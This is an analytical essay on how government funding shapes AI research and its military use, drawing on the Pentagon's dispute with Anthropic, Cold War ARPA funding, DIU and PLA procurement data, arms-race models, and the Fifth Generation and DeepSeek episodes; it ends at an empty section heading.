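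Huamani (2026) reported in *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* that OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of the government's first measures against Anthropic. But replacing Claude was not easy. American planners had used it that same month to help select targets in Iran, and the 180-day limit suggests the Pentagon expected the removal to take time.

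Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite results:

- On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company mainly for criticising its views, which neither the Constitution nor the law it had invoked allowed. Her order left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude and choose another supplier, as Popular AI (2026), in *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, explained.
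- On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. It upheld the exclusion of Claude under a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains and found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk.

Anthropic was weighing its options after the second ruling, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026). The exclusion also applies to defence contractors when they do Pentagon work, so Anthropic can lose far more than its own contract. CCIA, a technology trade association, objected to the appeals court's decision in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), arguing that it widened the range of conduct that can count as a supply chain risk and left contractors less certain of their position.

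The Pentagon and Anthropic were arguing about how the Pentagon could use an existing model, not about what Anthropic should research next, but the dispute is still a good test of what a funder can demand. Neither an award worth up to $200 million nor the threat of exclusion persuaded Anthropic to drop its two prohibitions. The Pentagon could take its business elsewhere and make refusal expensive. Other laboratories will have noticed this, so the exclusion may influence their terms more than it influenced Anthropic's.

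### Influence without a subsidy

Governments can also influence research that they haven't paid for. In 2026, while testing unreleased models, Anthropic and OpenAI separately discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and both told the US government. The Trump administration then asked the laboratories to pause this research, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026). The speed of the work alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, and some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the research. It was unclear whether all the laboratories had agreed to pause.

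On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI published a joint statement that announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to their findings, would not publish their methods, and were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They defended the research, citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate work would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. Three days later, the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for a pause (Barrett, 2026, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*).

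It is therefore uncertain what the agency asked for. The government's influence on publication is much clearer, since the companies say they consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. VandeHei, who does not name his sources, also reports that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

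Success in restricting cryptography research is weak evidence that the government could get a laboratory to do research of its choosing. A company can keep a result secret just by agreeing not to publish it, but to produce a new military tool it has to find staff, computing and an idea that works.

It also helped that the two sides wanted much the same thing, since a government needs much less leverage over a company that already agrees with it. Neither company had anything to gain from criminals breaking into banks, and both were already replacing their own vulnerable encryption. In February Anthropic had refused terms it considered dangerous, yet it later worked closely with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon.

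### Where a funder's leverage comes from

When the two sides disagree, the government's share of the company's business matters a great deal. A condition that customers or employees dislike may cost a company sales elsewhere. If all its sales are equally profitable, it should refuse the condition when

share of other sales lost > government contract ÷ other sales

The table applies this rule to three invented companies.

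| Company | Government contract | Other sales over the same period | Loss of other sales that would justify refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier laboratory | $200 million | $20 billion | More than 1% |
| Medium-sized software firm | $20 million | $100 million | More than 20% |
| Small research contractor | $1.5 million | $0.5 million | None, since the contract is worth more than all its other sales |

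The small contractor would accept almost any terms, but the Air Force study gives a reason to doubt the value of this kind of control. Awards for work the Air Force specified kept firms coming back to SBIR but did not lead to more patents or defence contracts. The easiest companies to steer may be those with little else to sell, since companies with the most valuable technology usually have many other customers.

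Computing chips and electricity may give governments more leverage than money, because a laboratory can find another investor more easily than another power grid. Several Chinese regions offer cheaper electricity only to data centres that use Chinese chips, and the US government can require suppliers to fill its priority orders first. So far, such powers seem to have affected where companies do their research and which hardware they use more than what they study. Withholding chips from a laboratory to change its research would also slow the progress the government was trying to encourage.

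The government's legal powers can reach much further than a contract, as they did in Anthropic's case, but courts can limit them and companies may respond by avoiding government work. Threats to use these powers are also less believable when the government depends on the company's product.

The Pentagon made awards to four laboratories, which gave it some protection against a refusal by any one of them. It would lose much of that protection if one laboratory pulled far ahead of the others. A large subsidy to a single national champion could therefore produce a better model but leave the government with less control over how that model is used.

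## Does subsidised research reach armed forces?

A laboratory can do the research a government wanted without any of it reaching the armed forces. The longest record of whether such research reaches them comes from American universities. The Pentagon paid for most early academic AI research, then withdrew much of its support for university science around 1970, so economists can study what the armed forces lost. The evidence on companies is newer, covers only a few years and consists mostly of contract counts.

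### How ARPA built academic AI

Philanthropy and industry, not the government, paid for the 1956 summer workshop at Dartmouth College that launched AI. The Rockefeller Foundation contributed $7,500, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). IBM employed one of the organisers and took an early interest in AI, but by about 1960 an internal company report opposed broad support for it.

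The US Air Force paid for almost all of the Logic Theorist, a 1956 program that proved theorems in logic and that many people regard as the first successful AI program. In 1962 the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA, later DARPA) opened an office for computing research. Its first director, J.C.R. Licklider, thought AI was a key to improving the command-and-control systems that commanders use to follow events and direct their forces.

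Licklider did not ask researchers to build such a system. Project MAC, an ARPA programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that let many people share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI, with few specific objectives. ARPA also built up AI research at Stanford and at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. For the first 10 to 15 years, leading researchers at these universities could work with almost no regard for immediate applications.

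ARPA reportedly spent more on AI in the 1960s than the rest of the world combined, according to the historian Thomas Haigh's column *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* in Communications of the ACM. Haigh is inclined to see the founders of AI as "brilliant boondogglers" who diverted a little Cold War money to their own interests. Other historians think the military shaped the field more deeply.

Much of what the laboratories produced was useful to everybody. LISP, a programming language that John McCarthy developed at MIT for AI research, influenced later languages such as Java. Armed forces have presumably benefited from Java, but so have banks and the armed forces of other countries. ARPA's money clearly built a research field, but it is much harder to name a weapon or command system of the 1960s that depended on it.

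### The Mansfield Amendment

Protests against the Vietnam War made military money unwelcome on many campuses. MIT's AI laboratory worked behind locked doors and barricades. Late in 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment, which barred the Pentagon from funding research without "a direct and apparent relationship to a specific military function". Congress softened the wording a year later but passed a similar restriction on ARPA in 1973.

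Dorothy Gilford, who handled research contracts for the US Navy, recalled in *A Conversation with Dorothy Gilford* (2007) that she stopped recommending projects that lacked a statement of their relevance to the Navy. Some university groups lost all their military contracts. *William A. Bardeen* (2026), a biography of an American physicist, describes a scramble to replace the money with funding from civilian agencies, which could not take over immediately.

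Adding a relevance statement to a project doesn't necessarily change the research. In *Department of Defense R & D in the University*, Glantz and Albers (1974) found little change in the Pentagon's work at Stanford, and argued that the Pentagon had been choosing research to meet its expected needs all along. But Stanford was one of the Pentagon's favourite universities, so it may have been better placed than most to keep its contracts.

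The effect on AI is also in dispute. *Man and Machine* (2013) describes the amendment as a significant blow that pushed DARPA towards applied projects and made visionary researchers harder to support. But Haigh points out in his Communications of the ACM column that the main American society for AI researchers grew from 1,241 members in 1973 to 3,500 in mid-1978. He suspects that the slowdown hurt a few famous laboratories while the field grew at many other universities. Membership figures can't show whether the new members' research was as good, or of any use to the Pentagon.

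### What the armed forces lost

*Retreating from Science* (Gross, Sampat and Zhang, 2026) measured the effects across all fields. Between 1945 and 1970 the Pentagon was one of the largest funders of American university research, and the most important one in engineering and the physical sciences. By the mid-1970s its university funding had fallen by nearly two-thirds, and it never fully recovered.

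Gross and colleagues compared early-career scientists who had Pentagon funding in 1970 with their peers, and examined the areas of technology most exposed to the cuts. Their method relies on the fact that the cuts came from political pressure, so a young physicist who lost a Pentagon grant had not necessarily done worse work than one with a grant from another agency.

Scientists with Pentagon funding were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and many moved to industry. Universities had fewer scientists, trained fewer PhDs and produced less research. Fewer PhDs entered the defence industry. In the most exposed areas, defence patenting linked to science rose at first and then declined for a long time.

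The early rise probably occurred because the cut released trained scientists to industry before it reduced the supply of new ones. In 1972, a defence company could hire a physicist whose training the Pentagon had paid for in the 1960s. By 1985, companies had fewer scientists to hire because universities had trained fewer in the 1970s.

A simple example with invented numbers shows how this could mislead an evaluator. Suppose the scientists who move to industry produce 20 extra defence patents a year. The shortage of new PhDs costs 4 patents in the first year, 8 in the second, 12 in the third and so on. After *n* years, the total change in patents is

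20*n* − 2*n*(*n* + 1)

| Years after the cut | Total change in defence patents |
|---|---|
| 5 | 40 more |
| 9 | None |
| 15 | 180 fewer |

An evaluator who reported after five years would conclude that cutting university research had helped the defence industry. The same delay could make new grants look harmful. A programme that trains AI researchers may at first draw people into universities, so the defence industry would have fewer of them until the students graduate.

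American science suffered in the 1970s for other reasons as well. *The last crisis of US physics* (Physics Today, 2026) describes how the Nixon administration made deep cuts to civilian research and physics entered a 15-year slump. The end of the Vietnam War also reduced demand for weapons, and defence companies with fewer orders need fewer PhDs. Comparing more exposed areas of technology with less exposed ones removes the effect of these events only if they affected both equally, and fields close to the military may have suffered more from all of them.

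Even so, this is the best evidence that public research money eventually affects military technology. It covers the path from university grants to trained people and defence patents, but not weapons in service. It also comes from a time when the government dominated research. Industry now funds about three-quarters of American research and development and the federal government less than a fifth, according to War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy. A university AI researcher who lost a Pentagon grant today would have many more alternatives, though most would be commercial.

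Some trained researchers also move abroad. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that 25% of scientifically active people with American science and engineering PhDs leave the country within 15 years, and that the rate is higher in AI. Some of those who stay cannot do classified work, because a security clearance normally requires citizenship. Paying to train 100 AI researchers therefore gives the armed forces and their suppliers far fewer than 100 additional people to hire.

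### Who uses Pentagon science now

Patents give a rough idea of where more recent research has gone. In *Evaluating Defense Basic Research Portfolios Through Patent-Paper Linkages*, Whitehair and Johnson (2026) looked for patents that cited papers funded by four Pentagon research agencies between 2010 and 2015. They found about 19,400 citations, roughly a quarter of them from companies with direct Pentagon contracts. That share was nearly the same for all four agencies.

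The other three-quarters of the citations came from companies and other organisations without such contracts. The research they cited may still reach the armed forces if they sell to the military later or sell parts to a contractor. But the one-quarter figure may also overstate military use, because a technology company that sells the Pentagon ordinary office software counts as a defence supplier even if its patent is for a phone. The comparison also doesn't show what would have happened without the Pentagon's money.

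Some links between research and weapons are clear in hindsight. Whitehair and Johnson trace guided weapons such as the Javelin anti-tank missile to DARPA's early work on lasers, electro-optics and microelectronics. One such success doesn't show how much other research never led to a weapon.

The Pentagon still tries to steer academic AI research toward military uses. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) examines its calls for research proposals and finds that researchers adopt military problems to win funding, while the Pentagon bases its plans partly on what researchers promise. This helps a funder attract good scientists, but the promised technology may still fail in military use even if both sides believe in it.

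### A catalogue for Pentagon buyers

Companies can reach the armed forces more directly because they make things that a military unit can buy. In 2015 the Pentagon created the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), with headquarters in Silicon Valley, to bring in technology from commercial firms. The DIU describes a military problem and invites short proposals. It pays some of the applicants to build prototypes, which is partly a subsidy, and lists successful products in a catalogue for Pentagon buyers.

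Kapstein, Ospital and Wolff (2026), in *Defence innovation and procurement reform*, estimated how a listing affects a company's sales. Their contract data covered about 118,000 Pentagon suppliers, including gardeners and cleaners, so for a fair comparison they matched 115 listed companies with 456 unlisted ones in similar places and industries that sold similar products. The two groups were also similar on average in age, revenue and number of employees.

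They then compared how each group's Pentagon contracts changed in the year of listing and the year after. A listing raised a company's chance of winning a contract in a given year by 11.7 percentage points. It raised the estimated value of the company's contracts by 447%, or by about 370% after further adjustment for company characteristics. It had no measurable effect on patents.

The enormous size of the second result depends heavily on companies that had no contracts at all. Economists often use logarithms to study sales because a change in a logarithm corresponds roughly to a percentage change. Zero has no logarithm, so Kapstein and colleagues first added $1 to every company's contracts. A rise from nothing to $1 million then counts as a gigantic increase, and the size of that increase depends on the unit of money used to measure contracts.

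Suppose 12 of 100 listed companies win a first contract worth $1 million each, and nothing changes for the other 88 or for the unlisted companies. The same method would give very different answers if the researchers recorded the contracts in thousands or millions of dollars:

| Unit of money | Average change in the logarithm | Estimated rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dollars | 1.66 | 425% |
| Thousands of dollars | 0.83 | 129% |
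| Millions of dollars | 0.08 | 9% |

If the 100 companies had previously sold the Pentagon a combined $50 million a year, their sales would have risen by 24%. The published 447% could likewise come entirely from 11.7% of companies going from no sales to about $2 million each. Kapstein and colleagues warn that their percentages are approximate. The 11.7-point rise is a better guide because it does not depend on the unit.

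Part of any rise in contracts also follows from the programme's design. A company is added to the catalogue only after its prototype has succeeded, and the catalogue exists to help the Pentagon buy the product. An unlisted company with the same revenue may never have built anything the armed forces wanted. The standard contract data also leave out payments for prototypes, so a company may appear to have no Pentagon business when it has been working with the DIU for a year. Some of the apparent rise may therefore reflect an existing relationship that the data had not shown.

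Kapstein and colleagues partly addressed the first problem by comparing listed companies with companies that joined the catalogue later. They found an effect of 16 points, but with only 53 listed companies. A comparison with companies whose prototypes narrowly failed would be stronger, and closer to the method that produced convincing results for the Air Force's small grants.

The benefit may not last. After adjustment for company characteristics, the chance of a contract was 14.1 percentage points higher in the year of listing and 7.8 points higher a year later, but the second figure is uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. Among the 65 listed companies that had never won a Pentagon small-business research award, however, the effect was still clear in the year after listing.

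Excluding those award winners also helps to separate programmes that are otherwise credited with the same successes. Anduril won an open Air Force award in 2019, joined the DIU's catalogue in 2021 and made $300 million in sales to the Pentagon in 2025. The Air Force and the DIU could each credit all of those sales to their own programme.

A contract doesn't show that armed forces are using a product, since it may pay only for a short trial. Congress's auditors have warned that the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) can't adequately measure whether it is solving the Pentagon's most critical problems on a large scale. They studied six projects and found that in the successful ones, the companies, the DIU and the product's intended users were in frequent contact. Data on training, maintenance and use in exercises would show more about uptake than contract values do.

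### Who supplies AI to the PLA

McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), studied how far China's policy of military-civil fusion had gone. For *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, they collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) awarded in 2023 and 2024.

The analysis focused on the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. It classed companies that reported state ownership as state-owned, universities and institutes as research institutions, and all other companies as "nontraditional vendors". This last group includes many private firms, but also some companies with informal ties to the state.

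| Type of supplier | Known value of contracts | Share of the total | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | $242.9 million | 63% | $747,340 |
| Nontraditional vendors | $100.8 million | 26% | $170,048 |
| Research institutions | $43.4 million | 11% | $161,438 |

Established suppliers still lead, with state companies and defence-linked research institutions making up 11 of the 15 organisations with the most contracts. China Electronics Technology Group, a state company that makes military radars and drones, won 90. The seven universities closest to the defence industry won 114 between them, and the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92.

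But the PLA also buys from many newer suppliers. Nontraditional vendors made up 243 of the 338 organisations and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups. Two-thirds of these vendors had opened since 2010. The most successful, iFlytek Digital, won 20 contracts, including one for a speech-processing and translation system.

Civilian universities also won contracts, some of them for applied work. Tsinghua University, for example, won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Eight of the 51 universities with at least two contracts did not appear in a well-known Australian database of Chinese universities' defence ties, so foreign partners could easily have missed their military work.

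The 2,090 notices that gave a price add up to $535.5 million over two years, a small sum in a country that spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its armed forces. The PLA does not publish secret contracts, which may be larger and may go to different suppliers. The public notices show that newer companies have entered the market, but not what share of all Chinese military AI those companies supply.

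The PLA's requests for bids show what it wants before it chooses a supplier. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 requests from the same two years. In many of them, the PLA asked for tools to combine data from different sensors, detect American ships and submarines, or help officers make decisions. In one, it asked for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

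Most requests had small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months, and none was for a major weapons system. The PLA appears to be using the requests to experiment and to reach companies that have not worked with it before. The requests show what the PLA wants, but it may never receive systems that work.

### How to test whether China's subsidies reach the PLA

Neither CSET study records which suppliers had received subsidies. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden shows how a company with government funding could become a military supplier. It opened in 2016 under a former engineer from a state aircraft-design institute and soon received large investments from the governments of Fujian and Guangxi. The PLA's Rocket Force later bought its TB-001 drone and has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan.

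The TB-001 case involves public investment, a nominally non-state company and a fielded capability. But the provinces may have invested on commercial terms, and an experienced military aircraft designer might have found other backers. The case is also evidence about drones, not frontier AI.

Researchers could test for a wider pattern by matching CSET's suppliers to the AI companies that Beraja and colleagues identified as having investment from government funds. They would need to match companies by registration number, because many have similar names, and trace subsidiaries to their parents. They should count only contracts won after the investment, because military suppliers can qualify for subsidies and an earlier contract may have led to the public money.

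The best comparison for the 243 winning nontraditional vendors would be losing bidders for similar contracts, whose names appear in many of the notices. The Chinese companies that the same study classed as AI firms are a worse comparison, because most of them never try to sell to the PLA. Government funds have backed only about 0.7% of those companies, so if 30 of the winning vendors, or 12%, had fund money, that share would look high. But if 12% of the losing bidders also had fund money, the investments would probably not have helped companies win.

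Even that test would miss companies that bid only because a fund had kept them in business. A comparison based on China's 2014 budget reform could include them, because the reform pushed some cities much further than others from subsidies towards venture funds. If companies in those cities later sold more to the PLA than similar companies elsewhere, the funds would be a plausible cause. This comparison would need contract data from before 2014, but the CSET notices begin in 2023.

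### Models that armed forces can buy or download

Frontier models reached the US armed forces mainly by a commercial route. Companies prefer to build general-purpose AI that the Pentagon can adapt later, as Bowne notes, and few investors fund technology with only military uses. In November 2024 Anthropic, the data company Palantir and Amazon's cloud business announced that they would offer Claude to American defence and intelligence agencies on a system approved for secret data. The Pentagon signed its prototype agreements with Anthropic and three other laboratories eight months later.

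Private investors paid to develop Claude, but public money helped fund almost everything around it, including the Maven targeting system. Palantir, which supplies Maven, also received early investment from In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture fund. It is therefore hard to say how much of Claude's military usefulness came from private money and how much from public money.

Openly released models are a cheaper option for the PLA. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at the PLA's Academy of Military Science, had adapted an early version of Llama, a model from the American company Meta, to answer military questions. Meta's licence banned military use, but the company had no practical way to take the model back. A year later Reuters found about a dozen PLA procurement notices from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek's models.

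Probasco and colleagues also report that the PLA uses Chinese language models trained on American chips. This shows that military researchers can start from a capable model without paying for its training, but it doesn't prove that any combat unit relies on such a model. DeepSeek had not yet taken outside investment, so the PLA was exploring models funded mainly by private Chinese money, just as the Pentagon was using privately funded American ones.

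When an army can already buy or download a good model, subsidising a new one adds only the difference in value between the two. Suppose a purpose-built model would be worth $300 million a year to an army, and a free one that costs the same to adapt would provide 90% of that value. The purpose-built model would add $30 million a year, so a $200 million subsidy to create it would take nearly seven years to pay off, and by then both models would be long out of date. The calculation would change if the missing 10% included something vital, such as the ability to work while an enemy jams communications.

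A government may also find it worth paying for control over the models its armed forces use. The Pentagon could not get Anthropic to drop its limits on how the armed forces use Claude, whereas an army that has downloaded a model can change it and keep using it even if the developer objects. A government might therefore subsidise a domestic laboratory to secure a supplier, or spend much less adapting an open model if it can accept one somewhat behind the best.

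Even a military that can download a model needs chips to run it. Probasco and colleagues found evidence that the PLA was seeking advanced American-designed chips. For China, subsidising more or better domestic chips could therefore do more for military AI than subsidising another language model. The United States can buy the chips, so it is more likely to lack secure data centres, usable military data and people with the clearance to work on both.

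## Do rivals respond by spending more?

A government that turns subsidised research into military strength may still gain no lasting advantage, because a rival can respond by spending more. Such a response is hard to prove, because two governments may raise their AI budgets in the same year either because one fears the other or because both have noticed the same promising technology.

### Richardson's arms race equations

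In the 1930s Lewis Fry Richardson, a British mathematician and pacifist, described arms races with a pair of equations. Suppose country A spends *x* a year and country B spends *y*. Each year their spending changes by:

change in *x* = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

change in *y* = *lx* − *by* + *h*

The numbers *k* and *l* measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's spending, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly the cost of its own programme restrains it. Richardson used *g* and *h* for grievances and ambitions that do not depend on the rival's spending. For AI, they can also include the appeal of the technology itself.

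Spending levels off if the pressure of cost outweighs the reaction to the rival (*ab* > *kl*). A's spending then settles at (*bg* + *kh*) ÷ (*ab* − *kl*). If *kl* is greater, each side's increases prompt further increases by the other, and spending keeps growing.

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, *k* and *l* are both 0.25, and *g* and *h* are both $5 billion, each country ends up spending $20 billion a year. Two countries that ignore each other, with *k* and *l* at zero, would also spend $20 billion each if *g* and *h* were $10 billion, so someone who saw only the budgets could not tell whether the countries were responding to each other.

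The difference appears when something changes in only one country. In the table, A's *g* rises by $5 billion for a purely domestic reason, such as an election.

| Annual spending, in $ billion | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change, in both cases | 20 | 20 |
| After it, if the countries react to each other | 33.3 | 26.7 |
| After it, if they ignore each other | 30 | 20 |

When the countries react, B matches half of A's increase. If *k* and *l* were 0.6 and everything else kept its starting value, each country's spending would never level off, rising from $20 billion to about $132 billion in ten years.

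Governments rarely provide such a clean test, and only a few can afford frontier AI. The next best evidence is a document in which officials give the rival's programme as their reason for spending, especially if they wrote it before they had to justify the spending to a legislature. Dates also help, since a programme that was under way before the rival's can't be a response to it. Even when a government is responding to a rival, the trigger may not be public spending, because a private breakthrough or an export control can cause as much alarm as a subsidy.

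### Japan's Fifth Generation project

The clearest past case began in 1982, when Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project. The project's engineers wanted to build computers that performed many operations at once and reasoned from stored knowledge. The aims were commercial and scientific, and Japan offered to share the results with researchers abroad. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) puts the total cost at ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million.

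The project alarmed Congress more than it alarmed American computer scientists. Edward Feigenbaum, an AI researcher at Stanford, told a House committee that the age of reasoning machines was inevitable. In a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck, he warned that Japan was about to take the lead. In April 1983, a senior congressional aide told Robert Cooper, the director of DARPA, that his agency seemed indifferent to the threat. The aide wanted DARPA to spend much more than the $50 million it was requesting for a new computing programme.

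That programme became the Strategic Computing Initiative. *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002) is a detailed history of it that draws on interviews and on papers former staff had kept at home. DARPA commissioned the book but withdrew its funding before Roland and Shiman had finished.

Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, wrote the first proposal in September 1982. He asked for $648–730 million over six years and justified the sum by citing competition with Japan, which he believed planned to spend five times as much as the United States on core AI technology. Kahn wrote the proposal for his own director, before anyone had to persuade Congress, so it is good evidence that Japan affected the size of the request.

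But Roland and Shiman also identify causes unrelated to Japan. Kahn thought that chips, computer design and AI were ready for rapid progress, and that budget cuts in the 1970s had left good university researchers short of work. President Reagan was already increasing defence spending. In Richardson's terms, *g* was rising as well, and nobody can say how much DARPA would have spent without the Japanese project.

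Better information about a rival may do little to calm a race if the officials who have it also want the money. Cooper and Kahn went to Japan to see the threat for themselves. They concluded that the Japanese were far behind and heading in the wrong direction, but they used the threat anyway. Cooper later admitted, "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," and said he had made the trip specifically to gather material for the argument. Congress approved the programme, and Reagan signed the bill in December 1983.

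DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the published plan, gives a different reason for the spending. American forces relied on computers to hold out against larger armies, and existing machines coped badly with surprises. The plan's summary does not mention Japan. It sets three military goals:

- a vehicle that could drive itself on reconnaissance and other missions
- an "associate" to help pilots handle too much information in too little time
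- a system to help the commander of an aircraft carrier group manage a battle.

Cooper had insisted on these goals because Congress wanted to know what it would get for its money. DARPA expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years, starting with $50 million in 1984. Only $6 million of the 1984 money was for the military applications, and most of the rest was for general research and shared equipment.

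### Britain and Europe follow

In July 1982 a British industry minister told Parliament that he had appointed a committee under John Alvey, of British Telecom, to advise on support for "Fifth Generation" technology. He noted that the term came from Japan (Hansard, 1982). The following April the government accepted Alvey's plan for £350 million of research over five years, about £200 million of it public money. The Ministry of Defence was to pay for work that mattered to the future defence industry.

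Britain responded to Japan mainly by moving money from other uses. Lord Trefgarne, who presented the British plan to the House of Lords, said Japan was making "a major national initiative" and that Britain had to respond. He admitted that he had no reliable figures for Japanese spending beyond those in Alvey's report. According to Hansard (1983), the British money would "not add to existing allocations" over the government's planning period.

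The evidence is weaker for ESPRIT, the European Community's programme, whose first phase had a budget of about 1.5 billion European currency units, half of it from industry. CORDIS's *European programme (EEC) for research and development in information technologies (ESPRIT), 1984-1988* lists its aims as giving European companies the technology to compete in the 1990s, encouraging them to cooperate and preparing international standards. None of these aims mentions a rival, and European officials had begun talks with the large electronics companies before the Japanese project started. ESPRIT was not a reply to DARPA's published plan either, because the proposal had reached the European Parliament (1983) by June, four months before that plan came out.

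American companies also responded by spending their own money. In January 1983 a group of them formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation. By 1985 it had 21 members and a budget of nearly $70 million. Congress helped, at almost no cost to taxpayers, by reducing the companies' exposure to antitrust claims.

| Programme | Cost | Evidence of a response to Japan | Military aims |
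|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation | ¥54 billion (about $417 million) | Not applicable | None |
| Strategic Computing | $1.0 billion | Strong, but mixed with other reasons | Self-driving vehicle, pilot's associate, battle management |
| Alvey | £350 million planned, about £200 million of it public | Strong, but no addition to existing budgets | Some defence research |
| ESPRIT, first phase | About 1.5 billion currency units, half of it public | Weak | None among its official aims |

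### What the race produced

By 1992 the Japanese government was willing to give the Fifth Generation project's software to anyone who wanted it, including foreigners. The project had missed many of its goals, according to a *New York Times* report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The computer industry had moved in another direction while the project kept to its original plan. The project's main benefit may have been the hundreds or even thousands of engineers it trained.

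Strategic Computing cost more than twice as much as the Japanese project, and neither produced a thinking machine. DARPA cancelled the self-driving vehicle, though researchers at Carnegie Mellon University continued similar work. It also cancelled the pilot's associate after the project had produced some useful components.

Battle management did better. By 1987 the US Navy was routinely using one of the new programs to track which ships in the Pacific were ready for sea. The software took 90 minutes to do tasks that had taken staff about 15 hours. A later addition to Strategic Computing helped plan supply movements for the 1991 Gulf War. Roland and Shiman repeat a claim that this alone justified everything the programme spent on AI, but they give no figures to support it.

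DARPA's Strategic Computing programme also helped companies build computers with thousands of processors working together. DARPA turned from machine intelligence to faster scientific computing, and it let the programme lapse in June 1993 without a public review. Thinking Machines, one of the main beneficiaries, filed for bankruptcy in 1994.

The American lead over Japan in AI grew during these years, but that is weak evidence that the response worked. If Cooper and Kahn were right about the Japanese project, the United States would probably have stayed ahead without responding. The case shows that a subsidy race can start even when the rival's project disappoints. It was enough that Japan announced an ambitious plan and American officials found the announcement useful. Japan was also an ally and its project was civilian, yet the American response came from the Pentagon.

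### How often one subsidy follows another

Evenett, Jakubik, Martín and Ruta (2024) covered far more cases in *The Return of Industrial Policy in Data*. They examined subsidies by China, the European Union and the United States, using records from Global Trade Alert, a project that tracks government measures affecting trade. When one of the three subsidised a product, there was about a 74% chance that another would subsidise the same product within a year. In separate statistical tests, which they call exploratory, governments were also more likely to act in a sector where others had acted before.

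The 74% figure sounds like retaliation, but it could arise without any. Suppose each of the other two economies has a 49% chance of subsidising a given product in any year for its own reasons. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.51 × 0.51 ≈ 74%

Large economies repeatedly subsidise some products, such as chips and batteries, so the background rate of subsidies for these products is plausibly high. To isolate the response to rivals, researchers would need to know that rate, meaning how often a government subsidises a product when its rivals have not recently done so. Counting subsidies also gives a small grant the same weight as a huge one.

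Product subsidies also differ from research subsidies. If China pays its battery makers to produce more, foreign companies lose sales and ask their own governments for help. Moretti and colleagues found that public research money can instead lead foreign companies to do more research. The 74% figure is therefore more relevant to chip factories than to training a frontier model.

### AlphaGo and China's 2017 plan

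In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. Elsa Kania, an American specialist on China's armed forces, reported in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017) that Chinese military thinkers saw the match as a sign that AI could help commanders make decisions. Go rewards long-range planning, and the program had made moves that experts did not expect.

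Chinese military researchers also treated AlphaGo as evidence of American power. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Xiao, which found that these researchers "viewed private firms' capabilities as an extension of state capabilities". If that view is common in the PLA, a breakthrough funded by Google could provoke the same response as one funded by the US government.

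China published its national AI plan in July 2017. Two professors who had advised the government told the *New York Times* that AlphaGo's victory had made a deep impression on Chinese politicians. The plan itself refers vaguely to "major developed countries" that had made AI a national strategy. The Obama administration had published such a strategy in October 2016, but it provided no new money.

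China also had its own reasons. Robin Li, head of the Chinese search company Baidu, had called for a state-backed "China Brain" project in March 2015, a year before the AlphaGo match. AlphaGo probably added urgency to a plan that China would eventually have written anyway. The episode is good evidence that governments react to foreign AI, but not that they react to foreign subsidies.

### American reactions to DeepSeek

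DeepSeek released its R1 model on 20 January 2025. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called the model "a wake-up call for our industries". A private breakthrough had again triggered the reaction. DeepSeek had no state investors at the time, and its money came from a Chinese hedge fund that Liang Wenfeng also ran.

OpenAI described DeepSeek differently, calling it "state-subsidized, state-controlled" in a letter to the White House that March. OpenAI was asking for government help at the time, so it had a commercial interest in that description. But a government can respond to a subsidy that it wrongly believes exists, much as Kahn's proposal relied on a very high estimate of Japanese plans.

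DeepSeek's release of R1 did not prompt Stargate, the mostly private data-centre venture that OpenAI and its partners announced the next day. They had been working on it for months.

The American measures that can be tied to DeepSeek were mainly restrictions. In April 2025 the House's select committee on China published a report on the company that called for tighter export controls. The administration limited sales to China of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. The White House soon asked Congress to cut public funding for AI research.

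The Genesis Mission came ten months after DeepSeek's R1. The order that created it refers to a race but does not mention DeepSeek. By November 2026, the two House committees were asking for an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, and they cited Chinese state support as a reason. This is a much clearer case of officials naming a rival's subsidy, but the committees can only request the alternative, and Congress has not yet funded it.

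### Chinese reactions to chip controls

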